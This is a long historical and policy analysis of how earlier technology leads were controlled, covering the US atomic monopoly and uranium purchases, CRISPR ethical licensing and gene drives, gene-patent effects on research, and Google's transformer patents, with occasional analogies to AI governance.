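The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It tried to keep this monopoly by controlling both the knowledge of how to make a bomb and the uranium every bomb project needed.

Both materials used in the first bombs came from natural uranium. Uranium-235, the form that can explode, makes up only about 0.7 percent of it and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms from uranium inside a nuclear reactor. Either way, a country needed many tons of uranium to make a few kilograms of explosive.

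### Szilard's secret patent

The first attempt at control came before anyone knew how to make a bomb. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit more atoms. He applied for a British patent in 1934 to keep the idea away from people who might misuse it, rather than to earn royalties. The Patent Office would normally have published the patent, so he offered it to the government to keep secret. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the Admiralty accepted early in 1936. The patent stayed secret until September 1949, the month Americans learned of the Soviet bomb.

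The website's description of Szilard as the legally recognized inventor of the atomic bomb is too generous, because he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. One of his main examples used carbon and beryllium and relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. In 1938 Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and physicists in many countries soon saw that this might make a weapon. The patent gave Britain no power over any of them, because it had no force abroad and couldn't deter people who had never heard of it.

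Szilard's foresight may have sped up the race. He understood at once what the discovery meant, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) credits their letter with eventually starting the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### Buying up the ore

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to control the world's uranium as well as the bomb designs. By the end of 1943 he controlled two of the three known sources, in the Belgian Congo and Canada, according to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*. The third was Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which Germany occupied.

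In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and to thorium, which can be turned into another bomb material. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey of ore in more than fifty countries. The Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by paying tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. Belgium granted exclusive rights to the output of its rich Congolese mine, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their ore from the Soviet Union.

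Secrecy sometimes made it harder to withhold uranium from the Soviet Union. In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds from the United States. American officials refused at first, but Groves had the order approved. He thought a refusal would reveal how important uranium had become, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*).

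In a letter of 3 December 1945, Groves told Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, how much the Trust had achieved. He gave three rough figures for uranium.

| Uranium | Share held by the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of producing countries | 97% | – |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that could be mined in ten years or more if cost didn't matter | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |

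The Trust also controlled about 65 percent of the world's thorium.

The Trust's lowest share, 35 percent, mattered more than the usually quoted 97 percent. It was the share of ore that only a buyer indifferent to cost would use, and a government that badly wants a weapon may be such a buyer. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, and that Soviet ore would probably be unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The Soviet government did disregard them, and a government cut off from AI chips might do the same if it wanted its own chips badly enough.

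### Where the Soviet Union found uranium

The Soviet Union began with very little uranium. Almost all its known deposits were in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where the ore was poor and scattered. Mellor reports that uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. Large searches in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police took over the mines and used prisoners to work them, and in spring 1945 they counted 430 tons of available ore. At the low grades typical of the region, that probably contained only a few tons of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, reported that his laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide that May.

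Germany had far more uranium, and the Western Allies tried to keep it out of Soviet hands. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an account released by the CIA, Lowenhaupt says they bombed the Auer company's uranium plant because it lay in the future Soviet zone. They also interned ten leading German nuclear scientists near London. But Soviet search teams found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at the bombed plant, and took Auer's chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, to the Soviet Union to help make uranium metal.

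Two Soviet physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found another large stock of uranium. They learned that a German company had sent it to a town called Neustadt, but Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth one they visited, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a leather tannery, in barrels next to the lead used on the hides.

Oleynikov estimates that Soviet teams took a total of about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany. Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, says 150 to 200 tons of uranium metal could be extracted from what the teams removed. Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, so the Soviet Union had passed his minimum about six months before he wrote.

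Mines in Central Europe supplied more uranium. The Red Army occupied Jáchymov in August 1945, and on 23 November, ten days before Groves's letter, Czechoslovakia secretly agreed to sell its uranium only to the Soviet Union, at a price that would cover costs and a normal profit. Zeman notes that the terms resembled those of the Western treaty with Belgium and that the Soviet Union may have copied them, since its spies kept Stalin well informed. The deposits across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, turned out to be the richest in Europe. Groves had mentioned neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany. He thought new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa.

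The mines needed workers more than money, so disregarding cost partly meant using prisoner labor. In 1948 German prisoners of war made up 3,563 of the 7,966 people employed at Jáchymov. Czechoslovakia's new Communist government then sent convicts, and by January 1950 about two-fifths of the prisoners there were political prisoners.

The Trust's advantage in ore had almost disappeared after about four years. In 1949 the Soviet Union's uranium supply was 86 percent of the American figure, according to Chernyshev, although the total it had accumulated was still only about a quarter of the American total. Roughly 73 percent of that Soviet uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also got more use out of its uranium. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (Högselius and Klüppelberg, 2024) describes an enrichment plant in the Urals that ran on uranium left over from plutonium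 production.

### How much time the shortage cost

Soviet participants left two estimates of how much time the German uranium saved, both from Kurchatov by way of Khariton. Oleynikov reports that Kurchatov believed it had saved the project a year, while Chernyshev reports that Kurchatov told Khariton it had brought the reactor forward by "several years". Chernyshev works at a Russian weapons laboratory and writes to celebrate its achievements, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of German uranium.

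A year seems more likely for the project as a whole. The first Soviet reactor, started in December 1946, held about 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor built to make plutonium for bombs, started in June 1948, held 150 tons. At the 1945 rate of mining, the Soviet Union would have needed many years to fill either one. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that by 1948 Soviet mines were producing enough uranium for industrial-scale work. So without the German stocks, the plutonium reactor might have started a year or two late, but probably not much later.

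| | First reactor | First bomb test | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | July 1945 | 31 months |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | August 1949 | 32 months |

The Soviet Union started its first reactor at the end of 1946, four years after the United States, and its first bomb test also came four years after the American one. Nearly all of the delay therefore arose before the end of 1946, when uranium was scarcest. Chernyshev argues that even an earlier decision to build a bomb would hardly have helped, because the country had no uranium for one.

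The Trust did not necessarily cause this delay. The German invasion of 1941 stopped Soviet uranium research for more than a year, and the country's known ore was poor before Groves bought anything. Physicists and graphite were scarce too. Only about 140 Soviet physicists worked on nuclear physics at the end of 1945, and the first reactor needed hundreds of tons of extremely pure graphite. The Trust's purchases may have delayed the Soviet Union by some months, but once the Soviet Union had the German stocks, the purchases probably limited the number of its early bombs more than they delayed the first one. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, while American reactors had made about 950.

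### What the spies saved

The monopoly also depended on secret knowledge, which had been leaking to the Soviet Union since 1941. Stalin's spies told him about Britain's study of the bomb within months of its completion, and by late 1942 Kurchatov had more than 200 intelligence reports on almost every part of the American programme. After learning in 1943 of the first American reactor, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on information from inside the British and American projects.

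Some useful information was publicly available. In 1946 a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of the American government's account of the project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth and priced at five roubles each. The account did not explain how to build the bomb, but it showed which approaches had worked, so readers could skip the others.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer, thought that former spies had claimed too much credit. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the bomb. Chernyshev takes a middle position, calling intelligence "paramount" until 1945 and the country's own work more important afterwards. Khariton had his own reputation to defend, but the uranium shortage gives his view some support, because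 a stolen design saves little time while there is no material to build it with. The time saved by spies therefore overlaps with the time saved by German uranium, and adding the two estimates would count some of it twice.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), American officials, scientists and intelligence analysts agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, which would have given the United States an eight-year lead. The lead lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

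Groves was among the most confident that the monopoly would last. In March 1946 he signed a letter expressing "serious doubt" that any country besides Britain and Canada could build atomic weapons within five years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union didn't have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to copying the Manhattan Project.

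Houghton blames the mistake on poor intelligence as well as Soviet secrecy. Groves's wartime organization had correctly judged that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the government dismantled much of it after the war. Analysts then guessed at Soviet progress from what the Americans and Germans had done, and because their guesses were reassuring, there was no pressure to find out more.

The West had some warning of the Soviet program. In 1946 the British learned that a ten-ton freight car of ore was leaving the Jáchymov area for a Soviet factory every ten days. They also learned that the Soviet Union had ordered a German plant to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. A shipping document later showed that calcium was reaching the same factory, and Lowenhaupt says this forced the conclusion that the Soviet Union was at least trying to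 build a large plutonium reactor. At that rate, the plant would have needed two and a half months to make the calcium for the reactor's 150 tons of uranium. But nobody in the West knew how far construction had got, and the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came as a surprise.

Anyone who hopes to use a lead for safety needs to know roughly how long it will last. The United States expected its atomic lead to last twice as long as it did, even though it controlled most of the world's uranium output.

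### A plan for an international monopoly

Some American officials doubted from the start that one country could keep the bomb to itself. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. Its five consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, their chairman, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed giving the monopoly to a new international body. Some current proposals for an international AI project resemble this plan.

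The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over only the activities that could lead to a bomb: mining uranium and thorium, producing bomb materials, and research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work themselves, including much of the research. The report's sponsors thought an agency that only policed national programmes had little chance of success, because a mine or reactor built for electricity could also supply a bomb. If only the Authority could own such mines and reactors, any national mine would break the agreement, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess what it was for.

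The United States would have disclosed its secrets in stages: first what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work, then most of the remaining science when the Authority began, then industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. The Authority would have taken over raw materials first and explosives last.

Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated how much time the first disclosure would save another country. If the country had the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years, the information might save it "as much as a year". If it worked more slowly, the information would make no appreciable difference. So even Groves accepted that the United States could tell its rivals a good deal without losing much of its lead, since most of the work lay in building the factories.

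In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, which was its only protection in an organization where the United States had far more allies. It proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

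Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign control of its mines while its rival stayed armed. By then Stalin had also committed to building a bomb. In January 1946, Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, told the UN that his country's uranium should never be used for mass destruction. His prime minister rebuked him because the ore already belonged to the Soviet Union under the secret treaty.

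### What the United States did with its lead

At first the United States didn't hurry to build more bombs. It had 6 in 1945 and 11 in 1946. The official history, *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes the programme that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947 as little more than the remnants of the wartime one. This fits the theory that the holder of a breakthrough will take its time if it has no rival, though postwar demobilization probably explains much of the slow pace.

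The pace picked up as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and the number of American bombs rose to 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The Commission also paid for work on reactor safeguards, the effects of radiation and peaceful uses of atomic energy, but Hewlett and Duncan describe an "inexorable shift" from hopes for the peaceful atom to weapons. The United States used much of its extra time to enlarge its arsenal and had no agreement with the Soviet Union when the monopoly ended.

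The monopoly also strained relations with Britain, a partner in the Trust. By 1948 Britain was planning to make its own plutonium.

### Did the monopoly make the Soviet Union hurry?

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, warned before the first test that the Soviet Union would do everything it could to catch up. He knew the Soviets had learned of the Manhattan Project, and he wanted the Allies to be open about the bomb and cooperate on controlling it. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, recounts how Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, also feared that sharing the work with Britain but not the Soviet Union could start an arms race.

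The Soviet project had begun in 1942, so the American monopoly didn't create it. But it was still small in spring 1945, when its only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and by 1951 the project employed 63,208 people. Zeman adds that Stalin already resented his allies for hiding the bomb from him.

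It is hard to say how much of this haste came from the monopoly and how much from the bomb itself. Hiroshima proved to every government that atomic weapons worked, and Stalin would probably have wanted one even if the Americans had shared their research. He would have had less reason to hurry if nobody else could threaten him with one, but by 1945 the United States had bombs, and openness could not change that. Bohr's proposal, made before the bomb was ready, might have changed how much the two sides trusted each other. Exclusive possession seems to have made the Soviet Union race harder, while the ore shortage slowed it a little.

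The hurry made Soviet work more dangerous. Builders often started on full-scale plants before the experimental ones had produced reliable data. At Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, hundreds of workers received very high doses of radiation, and the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River and a nearby lake. Högselius and Klüppelberg write that Soviet leaders were in too much of a hurry to let concerns about health or the environment slow them down. In 1957 a waste store at Mayak exploded, and the authorities evacuated villages with 10,180 inhabitants. The American monopoly kept other countries from having the bomb for four years, but it gave the United States no control over how safely the Soviet Union built its own.

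After the monopoly ended, the Americans hurried in turn. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States set off its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own first thermonuclear weapon, a different and less powerful design, nine months later.

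## Gene-editing licences that forbid dangerous uses

James Watt, the Wrights and AT&T used their patents to make money or protect a business. The Broad Institute, a research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, has also used its gene-editing patents to stop companies from doing things it considers dangerous or wrong. This is probably the closest precedent for what a safety-minded owner of an AI method might try.

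CRISPR is a way of changing DNA at a chosen place. A short guide molecule leads a cutting protein, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, scientists can disable a gene or insert a new one. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier described the method in 2012. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) says that it is cheap and easy, and has worked in every type of organism scientists have tried. Any rule about CRISPR therefore has to cover many laboratories.

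Most edits affect only one patient, plant or animal. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations inherit the change. A gene drive spreads a change through a wild population. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive carries its own CRISPR machinery, which cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In an idealized example, 1 percent of a population carries two copies of a drive that always copies itself and does its carriers no harm. About 2 percent of the next generation will carry it, then 4 percent, and 92 percent by the eighth generation. An ordinary gene would stay at about 2 percent. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but it might also wipe out a species or disrupt an ecosystem.

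### What the licences forbid

In 2014 Broad gave the company Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to develop human therapies. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells for any purpose, or animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

In 2016 Broad licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto and set three limits on agricultural use, which Rozen explains in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Licensees may not make gene drives. They may not create "terminator" crops, whose sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new ones every year, though they may edit naturally sterile plants. And they may not edit tobacco, except as a laboratory model or to manufacture something other than tobacco products.

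The Broad Institute has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014. Its current policy, in *Licensing gene editing systems*, covers newer editing tools as well as Cas9 and states that "we do not license the technologies for human germline editing". The institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* also list the banned agricultural uses as examples of what would be irresponsible given current science and "societal consensus".

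It is hard to tell whether these bans have stopped anything a company wanted to do. Nobody had ever sold terminator seeds, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. A ban on something profitable would be a harder test. Guerrini and colleagues note that licensees generally expect a discount for accepting such limits, so an owner that needs the money may not impose them.

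### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

Universities and other nonprofits, which do most of the work on gene drives, can use Broad's patents for research without a written licence. Broad's ban on gene drives therefore applies mainly to companies that weren't developing them.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, wanted to close this gap. He worked out how to make a CRISPR gene drive in 2014, mostly on paper, and co-authored a patent application that Harvard filed. A few months later, a California laboratory that had independently thought of the idea used it to turn dark fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safeguards. Esvelt feared that an escaped fly could spread the change across the country.

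MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) describes Esvelt's plan to use patents to make scientists disclose their planned experiments before starting them. They would also have to follow containment measures that he and other scientists had agreed on in 2015. Anyone who refused would have to work on something else. American patent holders traditionally don't sue academic researchers, but the law allows it, and Esvelt wanted to test this. The law professor Jacob Sherkow thought a patent holder could impose such terms, but that Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence.

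Esvelt said that most scientists would accept openness as long as everyone else was open too. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, when the danger is in a middle range, each firm will hold back only if it expects the other to. A patent holder who could sue anyone who stayed secretive might assure scientists that others would be open.

The plan seems to have worked only in part. In slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) credited intellectual property with keeping gene drives entirely non-profit. But he was still asking for a registry that would require researchers to publish their proposals before starting experiments, which suggests that patents hadn't made them publish. A year later, Scheinerman and Sherkow still described his patent scheme as a proposal.

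### Who has to obey, and who checks

Because no inspector enforces patents, the owner has to discover any infringement and pay for the lawsuit. If the owner wins, a court may order the infringer to stop or to pay damages, typically a royalty, and a licence can add other penalties. But infringement isn't a crime. These remedies work well against a seed company whose products the owner can buy and test. They are much weaker against a hidden experiment, and a court order can't contain a gene drive that has already escaped. Similar licences for AI would have the same weakness against a developer that trains its models in secret.

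Applicants filed the first American CRISPR patents in 2012, so the usual twenty-year term should start running out around 2032. Guerrini and colleagues consider the time limit an advantage, because a ban would last long enough for legislators to decide and then end automatically. If legislators did nothing, though, anyone could then use the technology for the banned purpose, however dangerous it was. The owner can also lift the ban much sooner, and Scheinerman and Sherkow warn that private restrictions "could rapidly reverse themselves".

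Broad doesn't own all the basic rights either. It has fought over them for years with the University of California, Berkeley, where Doudna works, and Vilnius University also holds important patents. Competing rights can strengthen a ban if a company needs permission from several owners, because any of them can refuse. For instance, Broad and the seed company DuPont Pioneer combined their rights in a joint agricultural licence. Pioneer contributed rights from Vilnius and from companies on Berkeley's side, but the joint licence still excludes gene drives and tobacco for human use, according to Feedstuffs' *DuPont Pioneer, Broad Institute partner on CRISPR licensing in ag*. Caribou Biosciences, one of those companies, also appears to exclude gene drives and human germline editing in its *Caribou Limited Use Label License*.

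If a company can choose between patent owners, however, it can avoid the ban by getting a licence from just one that permits the use. Its options may depend on the country. By 2021 the University of California had largely won the patent dispute in Europe, so Broad's licence terms had less force there. Researchers can also use older gene-editing tools, such as zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, which don't depend on CRISPR patents.

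### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them immune to HIV by changing a gene called CCR5. He later claimed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

Broad had forbidden this use for four years, but its ban bound only the companies that had signed its licences, and its American patents had no force in China. The Center for Genetics and Society's *China sides with Emmanulle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna in CRISPR patent war* (2017) reports that the Chinese patent office had granted a CRISPR patent to Charpentier and Doudna's side, which may therefore have been better placed than Broad to sue. But a patent holder can't stop an experiment it doesn't know about, and the girls had already been born when the news came out.

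A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and the authorities banned him from work on assisted reproduction. According to a Hastings Center commentary, his breaches of China's gene-editing rules were not themselves crimes, so the case rested on the charge of practising medicine without a licence. China has since tightened its rules. The criminal law didn't prevent the births either, but prison probably deters imitators more than a possible royalty claim would.

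Licences probably work better on companies that need investors and expect to sell openly. Sherkow and two colleagues proposed in 2021 that patent holders write bans on germline editing into their licences. Sherkow told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this was "not a complete solution by any means", because it relied on private interests to prevent social harms. Such a ban might still help against a clinic that advertised edited babies to foreign customers, since the patent holder could see the advertisements and could act if it held a patent in the clinic's country.

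### Should a patent owner make these rules?

The main argument for private bans is that legislators are slow. Guerrini and colleagues point out that a patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus and, as the inventor, may see the dangers first. Courts will enforce the owner's licences, whereas professional guidelines are usually voluntary. Broad's agreement with Editas supports the point about speed, since it dates from 2014, the year before groups of scientists publicly urged colleagues not to use germline editing in patients.

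Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, welcome bans with good aims but object that nobody chose the people who set them. They warn that another owner could use the same power badly, and cite Myriad Genetics, which used its patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer to stop competitors from offering cheaper and broader tests. They also fear that private bans will make legislation seem less urgent, and that good intentions will fade as universities become more commercial.

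The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy proposes that the government use the patent system instead, with advice from a committee of officials and other experts. One of her models is a 1940s law in which Congress made atomic weapons unpatentable and subjected some related inventions to compulsory licences. Feeney and colleagues reply that a committee would have to settle the same moral disagreements as a legislature and would lose much of the speed of private licensing.

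The objection to private rules seems weak for germline editing, because scientists and governments broadly agreed that nobody should yet use it to make babies. It is stronger for tobacco, because smoking is deadly but legal, and the harm comes from the cigarettes, not from gene editing. Broad's ban, which many people would approve of, shows that an owner can forbid a lawful use because it disapproves of the product. An owner can move faster than a legislature partly because it doesn't have to persuade anyone who disagrees.

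### Do exclusive rights slow genetic research?

Broad tries to stop particular uses while encouraging the rest of the field. Economists have also measured whether exclusive rights to human genes slow research in general, and their results differed for contracts and patents.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, posted its data online within a day. The company Celera started a rival effort in 1998 and published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. Celera controlled its data by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it finished in 2003. People could view Celera's data only if they agreed not to redistribute it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product that used the data had to negotiate a licence.

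Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled, about 6 percent of all known genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per gene on how these genes were linked to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first. After adjusting for how much scientists had already published about each gene, Williams estimated that Celera's control had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

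Williams then compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications give no sign that it released the more promising ones first. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon became similar, but scientists' knowledge of the later group lagged for years. The results are consistent with an extra year of Celera's control causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

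Celera may nevertheless have sped up genetics as a whole. After the company entered the race to sequence the genome, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft before its near-perfect sequence. Many observers credit Celera with the change. If they are right, the prospect of exclusive rights sped up the race, even though the rights later slowed work on a small share of the genes.

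Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no such slowdown from patents. Scientists had already been studying the patented genes more before anyone patented them, which could explain why 13.6 percent of patented genes had a diagnostic test and only 6.2 percent of unpatented ones did. Sampat and Williams therefore compared 4,858 genes in successful patent applications with 10,666 that appeared only in unsuccessful ones. The two groups attracted similar amounts of research both before and after the applications, and the estimates rule out a change of more than about 2 percent in papers or clinical trials. Diagnostic tests were slightly rarer for the patented genes, by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 12 percent.

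As a check, they used the fact that some patent examiners approve many more applications than others. Applications are assigned to examiners almost at random, so getting a lenient one raises the chance of a patent but is largely unrelated to the gene's value. With this method, they also found that patents had little effect on papers or trials, although they couldn't rule out a large drop in diagnostic tests.

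Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains the difference between the two studies. The patent office required applicants to list their gene sequences, which went into the open databases that researchers used every day, even when the application failed. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of those databases, so fewer scientists would come across a promising Celera gene. They could study a patented gene freely and seek a licence if they found something to sell.

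Other possible reasons are that gene patents were narrower than people feared and that their owners rarely went to court. The study compares only genes that were public, so it can't show what would have happened if the unsuccessful applicants had kept their sequences secret. Celera turned to restrictive contracts after failing to get most of the patents it wanted. The US Supreme Court expected to make research easier when it struck down some of Myriad's gene patents in 2013, but Sampat and Williams warn that companies that can't get patents may choose secrecy instead.

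## Google's transformer patent and the limits of patenting AI methods

Google has held patents since 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading AI models. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone over them, and its competitors have built their businesses on the design. Google was slow to release its own chatbot, which some people take as evidence that a leader without close rivals is more careful.

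A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Earlier models mostly processed tokens one after another, so much of the work couldn't run in parallel. A transformer relates tokens to one another through a calculation called attention. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with other tokens' keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", a model processing "it" might give "dog" a weight of 0.8, so most of the information the model adds to "it" comes from "dog". During training, a transformer can do this for every token in a passage at once. Eight Google researchers introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which reported better translations after much less training.

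### What Google patented

Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the transformer paper appeared. Lists of the inventors' patents, including Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* and *Ryan Sepassi* and Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, show at least five American patents.

| US patent | Subject | Date of grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,452,978 | The original transformer | October 2019 |
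| 10,719,764 | The original transformer, with broader claims on the decoder | July 2020 |
| 11,556,786 | Decoder-only transformers | January 2023 |
| 11,886,998 | Decoder-only transformers | January 2024 |
| 12,354,005 | Decoder-only transformers | July 2025 |

Google's transformer patents probably cover OpenAI's GPT-2, even though it uses only part of the original design. The original transformer had an encoder, which read a sentence in one language, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. GPT-2 has only a decoder, and a common explanation for why OpenAI was free to use the design, suggested by a commenter in the forum thread *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, is that Google's patent therefore didn't cover it. But the first claim of the second patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez et al., 2020), covers a decoder that applies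 attention to the text it has already produced, and it doesn't mention an encoder. Lawyers could still argue over whether a GPT model takes its input in the way the claim requires, though Google's three later patents, on decoder-only models, leave less room for that argument.

If valid, the first two patents should last until about May 2038, as long as Google pays the maintenance fees. Calvin and Leung listed these in 2020 as $12,600 over the life of a patent, a trivial amount for Google.

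### Why Google has not used the patents

When a university foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026, Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) described the case as probably the first patent suit against the company. So Google had apparently never sued Anthropic for patent infringement, even though Anthropic was one of its closest competitors.

Google told a reporter in 2018 that it holds patents defensively, "not with the intent to start fights with others". One of its patent lawyers had earlier compared the system to mutually assured destruction, in which each company collects patents so that it can sue back. According to Calvin and Leung, in 2011 Apple and Google each spent more on their smartphone patent fight than on research and development, and Google paid $12 billion for Motorola, largely for its patents. Suing OpenAI would have risked a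 similar fight with Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, which held more American machine-learning patents than anyone else. A court might also have struck down the transformer patents.

Google had other reasons to hold back. In 2014 it joined Amazon and Facebook in telling the Supreme Court that abstract software patents were a "plague" on the industry. Many AI researchers dislike patents on general methods, and Google needed to hire them. Another commenter in *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* argued that suing American rivals would have strengthened calls to break up big technology companies and looked bad while the United States was competing with another country. These motives are plausible, but nobody outside Google knows how much each mattered.

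Publishing the method probably sped up the race more than the patents slowed it. *Meet the $4 Billion AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) explains that technology companies often shared new techniques, and that the researchers hadn't realized how important theirs was. By the time the first patent issued in October 2019, OpenAI had released GPT-2.

### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but let almost nobody outside the company use it. In August 2022 it opened a restricted version to small groups of testers. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public that November. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later, opened it to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. The opinion column *Google is losing control* accused the company of rushing. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake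 about a space telescope, and Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* notes that the AI summaries Google later added to its search results also had early problems.

This looks a lot like Arrow's replacement effect. Google made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have replaced some of those searches. OpenAI had no search business to lose. Google had faced a similar threat a decade earlier, when its managers feared that Apple's voice assistant Siri would take away search traffic. They began to pay more attention to a small group working on direct answers to questions, which included one of the transformer's future inventors.

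But Google also had reasons for caution unrelated to its lead. Chatbots made things up, and people relied on Google for facts. Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Each chatbot answer also cost far more than an ordinary search. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's success could have come sooner, says former Google AI researcher* (2024) reports that one of the transformer's inventors thought a product like ChatGPT could have appeared earlier. It attributes some of the delay to Google's conservatism.

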